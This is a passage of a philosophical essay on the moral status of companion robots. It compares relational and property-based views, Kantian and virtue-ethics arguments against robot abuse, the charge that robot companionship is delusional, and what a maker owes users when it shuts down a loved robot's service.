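Her alternative is an "eco-relational" approach, named after the Greek word for house. She wants ethicists to consider animals, robots and other non-human things when they first define concepts such as autonomy and responsibility, instead of defining these for humans and then asking whether a robot qualifies. People and machines can also act together, in what she calls hybrid actions. On this approach, the woman and the robot do the washing together, so she is neither simply washing herself nor simply being washed.

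But the mechanical arm also helped with the washing. If the companion's claim to moral status rests on being part of the household and its activities, the faceless arm and the bath seem to have similar claims. Some readers will welcome this. Puzio cites African environmental philosophers who think rivers deserve moral consideration because the lives of others depend on them. But the woman's affection for the companion would then matter much less to its status than she supposes, and it would be hard to say which of the many things she depends on she could wrong.

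Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply to this and similar criticisms that they meant to make the moral importance of properties depend on the relationship, not to disregard properties altogether.

### Loved and unloved robots

The four cases in the table show the difference between a relationship creating a robot's moral status and revealing it. In all four, the relationship is assumed not to have changed what the robot is like inside.

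| Case | If relationships create status | If relationships only reveal status |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical robots, one loved and one in a warehouse | The loved robot may have status that the other lacks | Both have the same status, or neither has any |
| A robot whose only friend dies | Its status may end with her | Its status does not change |
| A person whom nobody loves | His status seems to be in doubt | He has full status, and others have overlooked it |
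| An owner who stops caring | Her robot may lose its status | Her robot keeps whatever status it had |

A relationist can accept that the two identical robots differ in moral status. Soldiers gave a military robot called Boomer two medals and a funeral, and Barrow notes that they would not have done this for every robot of the same model. Similarly, a banknote in a shopper's purse is money, while a physically identical one still at the printing works may not be.

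However, the comparison with money may not help the woman. A note is money because people accept notes of that kind, whether or not anyone is fond of a particular one. If society came to treat companion robots as companions, the robot in the warehouse might gain moral status too, much as people think they can wrong a stray dog. Until then, her own robot would have none. Her robot is more like an heirloom. A family may treasure a clock while an identical one sits unsold in a shop, but nobody thinks the treasured clock can be wronged.

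On Quick's account, how people experience a robot affects what they owe it. People who genuinely experience a robot as having no experiences do nothing wrong by leaving it out of their moral thinking, so a warehouse worker who moves robots in sealed boxes is not at fault. If he opened a box and the robot wished him good morning, he might within seconds perceive it as an experiencing Other, and would then owe it some consideration.

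Suppose the woman dies, and her daughter comes to clear the flat. The robot, which has hardly spoken to anyone but the mother, asks when she will be back. If the robot's status depended only on its relationship with the mother, the daughter could now scrap it without wronging it, though doing so before her mother's death would have wronged it. A relationist could reply that the daughter and the neighbours knew about the relationship too, and that the robot still has its history. *Research on the moral status of social robots based on relational continuity* (Liu and Wang, 2026) proposes an account on which moral status depends on such continuity and on being irreplaceable to others.

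This works if somebody remembers, but if nobody does, the relationist must either accept that the status has ended or say that it continues because of something about the robot, such as the memories it stores. The second answer makes moral status depend on a property again. The daughter may still have good reasons to keep the robot that concern her mother rather than the robot, for example that her mother asked her to.

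The unloved person is a more serious problem for this view, because nobody thinks it is acceptable to mistreat a hermit who has no friends or family. Relationists can reasonably answer that relationships include much more than love. The hermit shares a language and a legal system with other people, and has a human face. On Levinas's view, any stranger who meets him has an obligation to him, whether or not the stranger likes him.

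If moral status were simply a social fact, slaves in a society that denied them any status would have had none, and the first person to object would have been mistaken. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh do not want this conclusion, since they criticise exclusion by powerful groups and see their approach as a way of questioning it. But to call the exclusion of slaves unjust, they need a reason why slaves were owed something before their society recognised it. The obvious reasons are that slaves could suffer and had lives of their own, which are properties of the slaves themselves. Levinas's appeal of the face could be another, provided that it binds even people who do not feel it. But in that case, their relationship with the slave only gives them an opportunity to notice his status and does not create it. Coeckelbergh acknowledged in 2013 that applying his approach to human beings would take further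 work.

Finally, suppose the woman tires of her robot and puts it in a cupboard. If her affection created its status, she could end her obligations to it by ceasing to care, which parents cannot do with their children. A relationist could reply that she took on a lasting responsibility when she brought the robot into her life. But a neglected child still has needs, which is much of why the parents' obligation survives. If the robot has no needs that matter to it, her obligation has to depend on her past commitment or on how other people regard the robot. A commitment to look after something need not be owed to that thing, as when a widow has promised her late husband to look after his roses.

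### Relationships that companies design

Henrik Skaug Sætra has argued that the relational view is a camouflaged version of the property view. How we relate to something depends on its properties, so in his view those properties are what ultimately determine its moral status. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh argue the reverse, that the property view is camouflaged relationalism, since people pick out the important properties only after they have begun to treat something as important.

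Sætra is surely right that relationships with robots depend partly on what the robots are like. Few people would grow attached to a companion robot without its voice and manner. But the properties that cause a relationship need not be what gives the robot its status. Watermarks help people trust banknotes, yet the notes' value comes from people's acceptance of them. His criticism therefore does not refute the claim that relationships create status. It is also compatible with the claim that relationships reveal status, because someone who holds that view can agree that they reveal a property of the robot.

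*Dangerous liaisons* (2025) argues that people's ways of relating morally to others are often mistaken, and that artificial companions make mistakes more likely because their makers design them to evoke moral responses. The companions display traits and imitate interactions that would be morally relevant in a human or an animal. If people cannot take these interactions at face value, they need some further norm for deciding in which relationships it is right to ascribe moral status.

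This is a problem for both claims. If relationships create moral status, a company could give its robots moral status by improving their scripts. It might sell a woman an update that made her robot act more attached to her, then remind her what she owed the robot when her subscription came up for renewal. If relationships only reveal moral status, the same update could make her think she had discovered a status the robot did not have. Even people sympathetic to a relational approach recognise the danger. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), which proposes its own relational framework, cites Muldoon and Parke's phrase "cruel companionship" for products that promise intimacy while ruling out genuine reciprocity.

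Coeckelbergh has a partial answer, since he thinks some ways of seeing a robot are better than others. He wants people to judge these ways of seeing in particular situations, drawing on the experience of those who live with robots as well as on abstract reasoning. That would help if, for example, owners who had noticed the sales technique warned new owners. But their warning would be that the robot only seemed to care, and that warning matters only if seeming to care differs from caring.

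One of Barrow's two other objections is that the view is human-centred, even though Gunkel criticises other philosophers for letting humans act as both judge and jury. Humans still decide which robots to bring into their homes and whether the resulting relationships count. Barrow admits that relationists could accept this, but it is still awkward for them. It is also a problem for the claim that relationships reveal status, because people might never form a relationship with a suffering robot in a plain metal box.

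Barrow also objects that the view cannot guide action. If a robot's moral status depends on each person's own relationship with it, a stranger seems to have no reason to treat a family's robot well, apart from the family's interests. Two people who relate to the same robot differently may also reach opposite conclusions, with nothing to show who is right.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that people set moral standards together and keep renewing them, so a standard can be relative to a society without being a matter of individual taste. This deals with the stranger as long as his society has settled the question, because he can't change the standard by rejecting it, just as he can't make money worthless by refusing to believe in it. Gunkel also favours ethical pluralism, which he considers a middle way between relativism and the belief in one absolute standard. Barrow objects that pluralists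 usually accept several basic values in advance, whereas Gunkel accepts none before the relationship begins.

Societies have not settled what people owe to companion robots, so people need guidance. Suppose the woman thinks she would wrong her robot by trading it in, and her daughter disagrees. If relationships reveal moral status, one of them is mistaken, and they could try to find out which. If relationships create it, there may not yet be a fact for either of them to be mistaken about. They would also approach the question differently. The daughter would ask the engineer what he found, while her mother would tell her to live with the robot for a while. Showler (2024), in *The Moral Status of Social Robots*, describes the wider debate as an impasse over method, because the two sides disagree about what kind of reasoning could settle a robot's status.

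## Judging the relationship without settling the robot's status

The woman and her daughter may never agree whether anyone can wrong a companion robot. They might still agree that a nephew should not kick it, or that its maker should not switch it off without warning. The separation thesis is the idea that people can make such judgments without first settling the robot's moral status.

The weak version of the thesis is that people can often tell how to treat a loved robot without knowing its moral status. The strong version is that the relationship has no bearing on the robot's status, and the status has no bearing on the worth of the relationship. Anyone who thinks relationships create moral status must reject the strong version.

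A person could accept the strong version and still reject the weak one. Even if the worth of the woman's life with her robot does not depend on whether the robot can suffer, its ability to suffer could still determine whether she may leave it in a cupboard with its arm jammed. The weak version therefore needs its own support, from reasons to treat a robot well that hold whatever its status. The obvious candidates are indirect reasons, which rest on people's interests or character.

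### Wronging the person who is attached

If the nephew smashes the robot, he wrongs his aunt, because he would cause her grief or destroy something she cares about deeply, and it is wrong to treat a person in either way without a good enough reason. This argument doesn't depend on what the robot is like inside.

Property law also gives grounds to fault the nephew, but it protects the robot's financial value, not his aunt's attachment to it. He could make good the financial loss by buying her the same model, much as he could buy a new puppy for someone whose dog he had run over. Suppose instead that he secretly destroyed the robot and replaced it with an identical one that held a copy of its memories, and she never noticed. Since she feels no grief, he has wronged her only if destroying the particular thing she loved is itself a wrong, as it would be if he melted down her wedding ring and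 left a perfect copy in the drawer.

This reason has limits. If the robot's arm starts to scald the woman, her daughter is justified in taking it away. The woman herself may scrap the robot once she no longer wants it. The same reason would protect a clock or a bundle of letters, so it does not depend on anything special about robots.

### Cruelty that spreads to people

Immanuel Kant believed that people have duties only to rationally autonomous beings, which for him excluded animals, although he accepted that animals can feel. He still criticised a man who has his dog shot because it is too old to work. Kant thought the man breaks no duty to the dog but damages the humane feelings he needs in dealing with people, since "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men".

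Kate Darling and others have extended this argument to robots. Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, sets it out for "sentient-like" robots, which look and behave as though they can feel:

1. People who regularly mistreat sentient-like robots are more likely to end up mistreating one another.
2. People should not do what raises their chances of mistreating one another.
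3. Therefore, people should not mistreat sentient-like robots.

Misselhorn (2023), in *Is Empathy with Robots Morally Relevant?*, argues that people feel empathy with robots that resemble humans or animals, that abusing such robots compromises the capacity for empathy, and that this capacity is an important source of moral judgment, motivation and development. On her argument, the nephew might harm himself morally even if he never hit anyone, for example by becoming slower to notice when a friend was upset.

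### Cruelty as a vice

Some people would blame the nephew even if they were sure that his cruelty would never spread. Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019), in *Sympathy for Dolores*, a paper named after a robot in the television series *Westworld*, defend this reaction using virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses and develops. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Conduct is blameworthy if it expresses or cultivates a vice.
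2. Social robots evoke the same habits of feeling and response that people have toward one another.
3. Someone who abuses a social robot therefore expresses and practises cruelty, even if the robot feels nothing.
4. So the abuse is blameworthy.

Cappuccio and colleagues blame people who abuse robots, even though they do not think robots have rights. They fault the abuser primarily for the character defect that the abuse reveals, and secondarily for strengthening that defect and setting a bad example.

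Cappuccio and colleagues use social recognition theory to explain why the argument applies to robots and not to cars. The theory holds that people's sense of who they are depends partly on how others acknowledge them. A social robot seems to acknowledge its user, usually as its master, and may accept any amount of rudeness. Cappuccio and colleagues fear that this will give people a sense of entitlement, which is a more realistic danger in most homes than torture. The woman in the bath might get used to ordering around a companion that never objects, and then become impatient with a nurse who does.

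One difficulty is that we cannot always infer a person's attitude from an action. In 2015, Boston Dynamics published a video in which an employee kicked a robot dog called Spot, which scrambled to keep its balance. Many viewers were upset, but the employee was demonstrating the robot's agility and was not necessarily cruel. Because the argument is an objection to the attitude behind a kick, it fits the nephew better if he enjoys the robot's cries than if he kicks it as he might kick a printer.

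In *Virtue and Vice in our relationship with robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow asks readers to imagine a former partner building a robot that looks like the reader and sexually assaulting it. This seems wrong whatever its effects, even if the person the robot resembles never finds out. But some of the wrong may be done to that person, because the robot represents them, so the example is less useful for judging cruelty to a robot that resembles nobody in particular.

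Sparrow also thinks that cruelty to robots can be a vice, but that kindness to them is not a virtue. Virtue requires practical wisdom, and a wise person directs kindness to creatures that can benefit from it. On this view, the nephew who kicks the robot shows a fault, but his aunt deserves no credit for covering it with a blanket unless she sincerely believes it can feel cold. Although the robot can neither suffer nor benefit, Sparrow's position is defensible if enjoying the appearance of suffering is enough for cruelty, while kindness has to aim at somebody's actual good.

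### Coeckelbergh's Kantian dog

Coeckelbergh has brought several indirect reasons together by asking readers to treat a robot as a "Kantian dog", a being that they assume has no moral standing of its own, or whose standing they know nothing about. He argues that people should still give such a robot "indirect moral standing" if any one of four conditions holds:

- Other people would regard someone who mistreated it as a bad person, or as a danger to humans.
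- A user has become attached to it and feels empathy for it, even if the relationship goes only one way.
- It takes part in play or work with people, and it is desirable or necessary for this to continue.
- Its user seriously doubts whether it lacks moral standing.

"Indirect moral standing" rests on the moral status of people, so it is not moral status in the usual sense. Coeckelbergh leaves open whether robots also have direct standing, though he says he does not see how they could.

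The first condition depends on what observers think. In a town where everyone finds it funny to kick robots, nobody would think worse of the nephew. Coeckelbergh replies that this doesn't mean "anything goes", because communities learn from moral experience which ways of living are bad for them. This seems right, but it means the town can be mistaken about the nephew, so his actual character matters more than his reputation, as in the argument about vice.

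The second condition restates the argument from attachment. The third protects useful machines, including the faceless mechanical arm that used to wash the woman, but only while they remain useful. It would not have helped the dog in Kant's example, whose owner had it shot because it was no longer useful.

Coeckelbergh's fourth condition differs from the others. He calls it indirect because it starts from a person's doubt, but that doubt is a reason for caution only because the robot might have moral status. A person can use the condition to decide how to act without knowing the robot's status, which supports the weak separation thesis. However, how cautious they should be still depends on how likely the robot is to have moral status.

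A robot's standing also depends on whose doubt counts. Coeckelbergh suggests that one user's doubt could be enough to give a robot some moral standing, though others may question it, and that widespread agreement would justify more. A manufacturer could then get its robots treated better by making their users unsure. This may do little harm if users only become gentler, but it may do more if a lonely man pays for repairs he can't afford because the robot has made him wonder whether it is frightened.

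### Evidence that treatment of robots carries over

Kant's argument about the dog depends on a causal claim that can be tested, but there is little evidence on whether it holds for robots. Flattery (2023) knew of no study showing that treating robots badly makes people more likely to treat humans badly. Coghlan, Vetere and colleagues (2019) called the idea of such a link, for kindness as well as cruelty, "controversial and underexplored". The Montréal Declaration on responsible AI, which they quote, nevertheless says that new technologies should not encourage cruelty to robots that look and act like humans or animals.

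Defenders of the argument therefore turn to similar cases. In 2020, the American Psychological Association concluded from a review of studies that violent video games are associated with more aggressive behaviour and less empathy. Other researchers have found no link with aggression, and nobody has shown conclusively that the games cause serious violence. Flattery points out that a decisive experiment would be unethical, so the lack of proof is unsurprising. He also thinks a robot that shares a room with its user may affect her more than a character on a screen does.

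He considers violence against animals a closer comparison, since animals also have bodies and respond visibly to pain. Considerable evidence shows that people who abuse animals are more likely to be violent to people, but it does not establish which causes which. A lack of empathy could explain both. Flattery replies that abusing animals may still entrench such a trait in someone who already has it. That is plausible, but weaker than the claim that abuse makes an ordinary person cruel.

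The philosopher Paula Sweeney objects that people believe an animal's cry comes from pain but that a robot's does not. The nephew may get used to hurting things he knows are unfeeling without getting used to hurting things that feel. Flattery answers that moral reactions often don't depend on such beliefs. Participants refused to attack Darling's robotic dinosaurs even though they knew the toys felt nothing. If people react to a robot's cry as they do to a person's, repeatedly suppressing that reaction toward robots might weaken it toward people.

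The experiments support only the first part of this answer, that people react to robots in spite of their beliefs. They are not evidence that suppressing the reaction weakens it elsewhere. A surgeon learns not to flinch when she cuts into a patient, but this need not make her indifferent when her son cuts his finger. People may also be able to learn to suppress their reactions only toward robots, though perhaps less easily if the robot talks and lives in their home.

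Researchers could study milder effects without asking anyone to be violent. They might randomly assign people either a companion robot that responds only to polite requests or one that obeys rude commands, then observe after some weeks how patiently each group treats a slow human assistant. This would test Cappuccio and colleagues' worry about entitlement more directly than comparisons with video games do.

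Some critics object to the conclusion rather than the evidence. They argue that if we should avoid everything that makes us more likely to treat other people badly, we might have to ban a third glass of beer and stressful jobs such as policing. Flattery accepts that the principle cannot justify a law by itself, but thinks it could support some protection for the robots most like humans or animals. Gunkel objects that the argument protects robots only for people's sake and so treats others as instruments. Flattery replies that this assumes robots are "others" in a moral sense, which defenders of the argument deny.

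He himself worries that the argument may be a better reason not to make such robots. If a robot that seems to suffer puts people's characters at risk, a law against hitting it is a second-best solution. He therefore proposes that designers minimise the appearance of sentience unless they have a stronger moral reason not to, such as an important use in health care. A transparent panel exposing the circuits would not be enough, because people might still react to the robot's cries. Misselhorn similarly concludes that we should consider carefully where to use robots that evoke empathy. This advice is hard to apply to companion robots, because their apparent feelings are often part of what makes them good company.

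### Robots that nobody loves

The argument from attachment protects only robots that somebody cares about. The arguments about empathy and vice also apply to robots that nobody is fond of, such as one the nephew buys just to torment. Flattery notes that a law based on the Kantian argument would forbid people to assault even their own robots, whereas property law lets them smash what they own.

But these reasons protect a robot only from certain kinds of treatment. Suppose a warehouse sends a thousand unsold robots to a recycling plant, where a machine crushes them in their sealed boxes. Nobody enjoys hearing them cry or has to suppress any pity, so the work is unlikely to make the workers crueller and may not express any cruelty. Of the reasons so far, only doubt about the robots' status could count against crushing them.

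Indirect reasons would give the least protection to a robot that had moral status without showing it, such as one that suffered but looked like a plain metal box. The weak separation thesis is therefore most plausible for robots that people love or that seem to have feelings.

This approach also becomes less helpful when kindness to a robot is costly. If the woman's daughter has to choose between paying for the robot's repairs and paying for a nurse, her mother's attachment is a reason to repair it, and so is any chance that the robot itself would be harmed. She can't weigh the second reason without some view of the robot's status.

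### The charge of delusion

According to the strong version of the separation thesis, the robot's status also has no bearing on whether the woman's relationship with it is worth having. This is doubtful if companionship is good only when the companion can care. Caring and moral status differ, since a robot might be able to suffer without caring about anyone. But both seem to depend on what the robot is like inside, so the engineer who learns whether it can care about the woman may well learn something about whether she can wrong it.

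Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, argued that giving robot pets to lonely older people as companions is misguided and unethical. The argument has four main steps:

1. The most important benefits of a robot pet depend on mistaking it, consciously or unconsciously, for a real animal.
2. To benefit much from one, its owner must therefore delude herself systematically.
3. People have a weak duty to themselves to see the world accurately, and such delusion violates it.
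4. It is unethical to design and make robots that presuppose or encourage the delusion.

The manufacturers also bore some responsibility. Sparrow quoted promotional material that described Sony's robot dog Aibo as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts" and a "friend for life". He suspected that most of the roughly 90,000 buyers at the time wanted an impressive toy, and he did not object to that. He was concerned about people whom Sony might persuade to treat Aibo as a substitute for a pet.

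He also thought it perverse to answer loneliness with machines, since many older people are lonely because of how society treats them. This criticism would hold even if no owner were deluded. It would apply to the woman's robot mainly if her family visited less because of the robot.

Whether the first step is true depends on the benefit. A robot that reminds the woman to take her tablets, or gives her a reason to talk aloud in the morning, can help her without her mistaking it for something it isn't. If she is comforted by the thought that it misses her when she is out, she does seem to need a false belief. But many owners and chatbot users feel attached while denying that the machine has a mind. Sparrow could say that they are unconsciously deluded, but he would then need evidence of the delusion other than the attachment.

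### Pretending and one-sided bonds

In *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, Rodogno rejects the claim that relations with robot pets involve sentimentality. He draws on work about the paradox of fictional emotions, the puzzle of how people can feel for characters they know don't exist. A filmgoer can cry at a character's death without believing it happened, and an owner who greets her robot dog may be pretending in a similar way.

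This reply answers the charge of delusion for an owner who knows that she is pretending, but it may not for others. A film ends after two hours, whereas a companion robot may greet its owner every morning for years, and she may gradually stop noticing the pretence. Companies also design some of these robots for care residents with dementia, who may not be able to recognise the pretence at all.

Damiano and Dumouchel (2020), in *Emotions in Relation*, respond to a similar charge by Sherry Turkle that bonds with robots are fraudulent because the robots feel nothing. They argue that emotions are important moments in a process by which two parties adjust their expressions and intentions to each other, not just private events. A robot that responds to its user's expressions can take part in this process to a limited extent. Its relationship with the user is then real and of a new kind, not an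 inferior copy of a human friendship.

Their account explains why a companion robot is more than a comforting object like a blanket. When the woman speaks sharply, the robot lowers its head, and she softens her voice, so each has affected the other. But Turkle could accept all this and still say that the robot does not care whether the woman is happy. If the woman wants to be cared for, calling the robot's responses part of a shared emotion does not give her that.

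Damiano and Dumouchel also warn that calling these bonds false may lead people to conclude that violence against robots is unreal too, and to see no harm in it. People need not conclude this, because they can think that the robot's suffering is simulated but that the nephew's pleasure in it is real. The argument about vice requires only that the pleasure be real.

A person may also value a bond while knowing that it goes only one way. The woman still talks about her late husband, and her love for him has value even though he cannot return it. Looking after something, such as a garden, can also give structure to a day. Hyodol is a harder case because the doll acts as though it needs its user. If the doll has no needs, it makes its user feel needed when they are not.

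UnHerd's *Robo dogs are man's best fiend* (2026) makes the opposite complaint about robot dogs, that they make no demands because they need no walks, leave no fur and will not die. Some of the people it quotes want one for these reasons, including a person who could not bear to lose another pet. For them, a less demanding bond might be a reasonable choice, even if it lacks part of what they valued in their dogs.

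If the woman discovered that a friend who visits every Thursday was an actor paid by her daughter, she would have reason to feel cheated. The conversations did cheer her up, but she valued his visits partly as a sign that he liked her. If she had known from the start that he was paid, she might have enjoyed the same conversations without being deceived. Similarly, the strong separation thesis is plausible for what she gets from the robot's conversation and routine, but not for her belief that it cares, because whether that belief is true depends on what the robot is like inside.

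### Switching off a loved robot

In 2006, Sony announced the end of its Aibo line, although the robot dogs had sold well and some owners considered them family. Ending production does not by itself stop the robots people already own, but if a companion robot relies on an online service, its maker can disable it in every home on the same day. Suppose the company behind the woman's robot plans to do this. Whom would it wrong?

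| View | Whom the maker would wrong |
|---|---|
| Property view | The robot, if it has the properties that matter and the shutdown harms it |
| Relationships create status | The loved robots, but perhaps not those in the warehouse |
| Relationships reveal status | Any robot that already had status, loved or not |
| Argument from attachment | The users, unless the maker has a good enough reason |
| Charge of delusion | The users, though mainly when it sold them the robots |

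On the property view, a painless shutdown might not harm even a robot that can feel. Much depends on whether the robot has an interest in continuing to exist and whether the shutdown is permanent. If the company kept the robot's memories and could restart it, switching it off might be closer to putting it to sleep than to killing it.

If relationships create moral status, the company's marketing may have helped give that status to the robots the company is about to wrong. Coeckelbergh's comparison with money makes this less likely for now, because no society has clearly settled that robots are more than things. A follower of Gunkel might say that each robot already has a moral claim on whoever meets it.

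The argument from attachment applies even if the robot feels nothing. People who lost a companion robot after only a few months have reported loneliness and distress, and the woman has had hers for two years. If the company encouraged her to confide in the robot and call it a friend, it gave her reason to rely on the robot, so it owes her more consideration than the maker of an ordinary appliance would.

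The company may still end the service, for example if it is bankrupt or the robot has become dangerous. But it could give users several months' notice, let them keep the robot's memories, and release the software so that somebody else could run it. If it can afford these steps and does not take them, it wrongs users by treating their attachment as useful for sales and irrelevant afterwards. An update that erased the robot's memories or replaced its personality could wrong them in the same way, even though the machine would still be switched on.

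If the company should never have sold the robot as a friend, it has an even stronger duty to be careful about taking the robot away. A supporter of Sparrow's argument might welcome the shutdown for ending a delusion, but the company would have caused that delusion and would now be ending it in the way most likely to hurt.

Arguments about empathy and vice matter less here, because the employee who shuts down the service may never see a robot stop responding. They would matter if the company scripted each robot to beg its owner to renew her subscription. That would exploit her compassion and might teach her to ignore pleas for help.

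Doubt about the robots' status is another reason for the company to store their memories. If anyone later found evidence that the robots could feel, the company could then reverse the shutdown. Storage may cost little, and users would have reason to want it anyway. Keeping every robot running for years would cost far more. If the company had to choose between that and paying its former employees' pensions, it would need to know whether it could wrong the robots.
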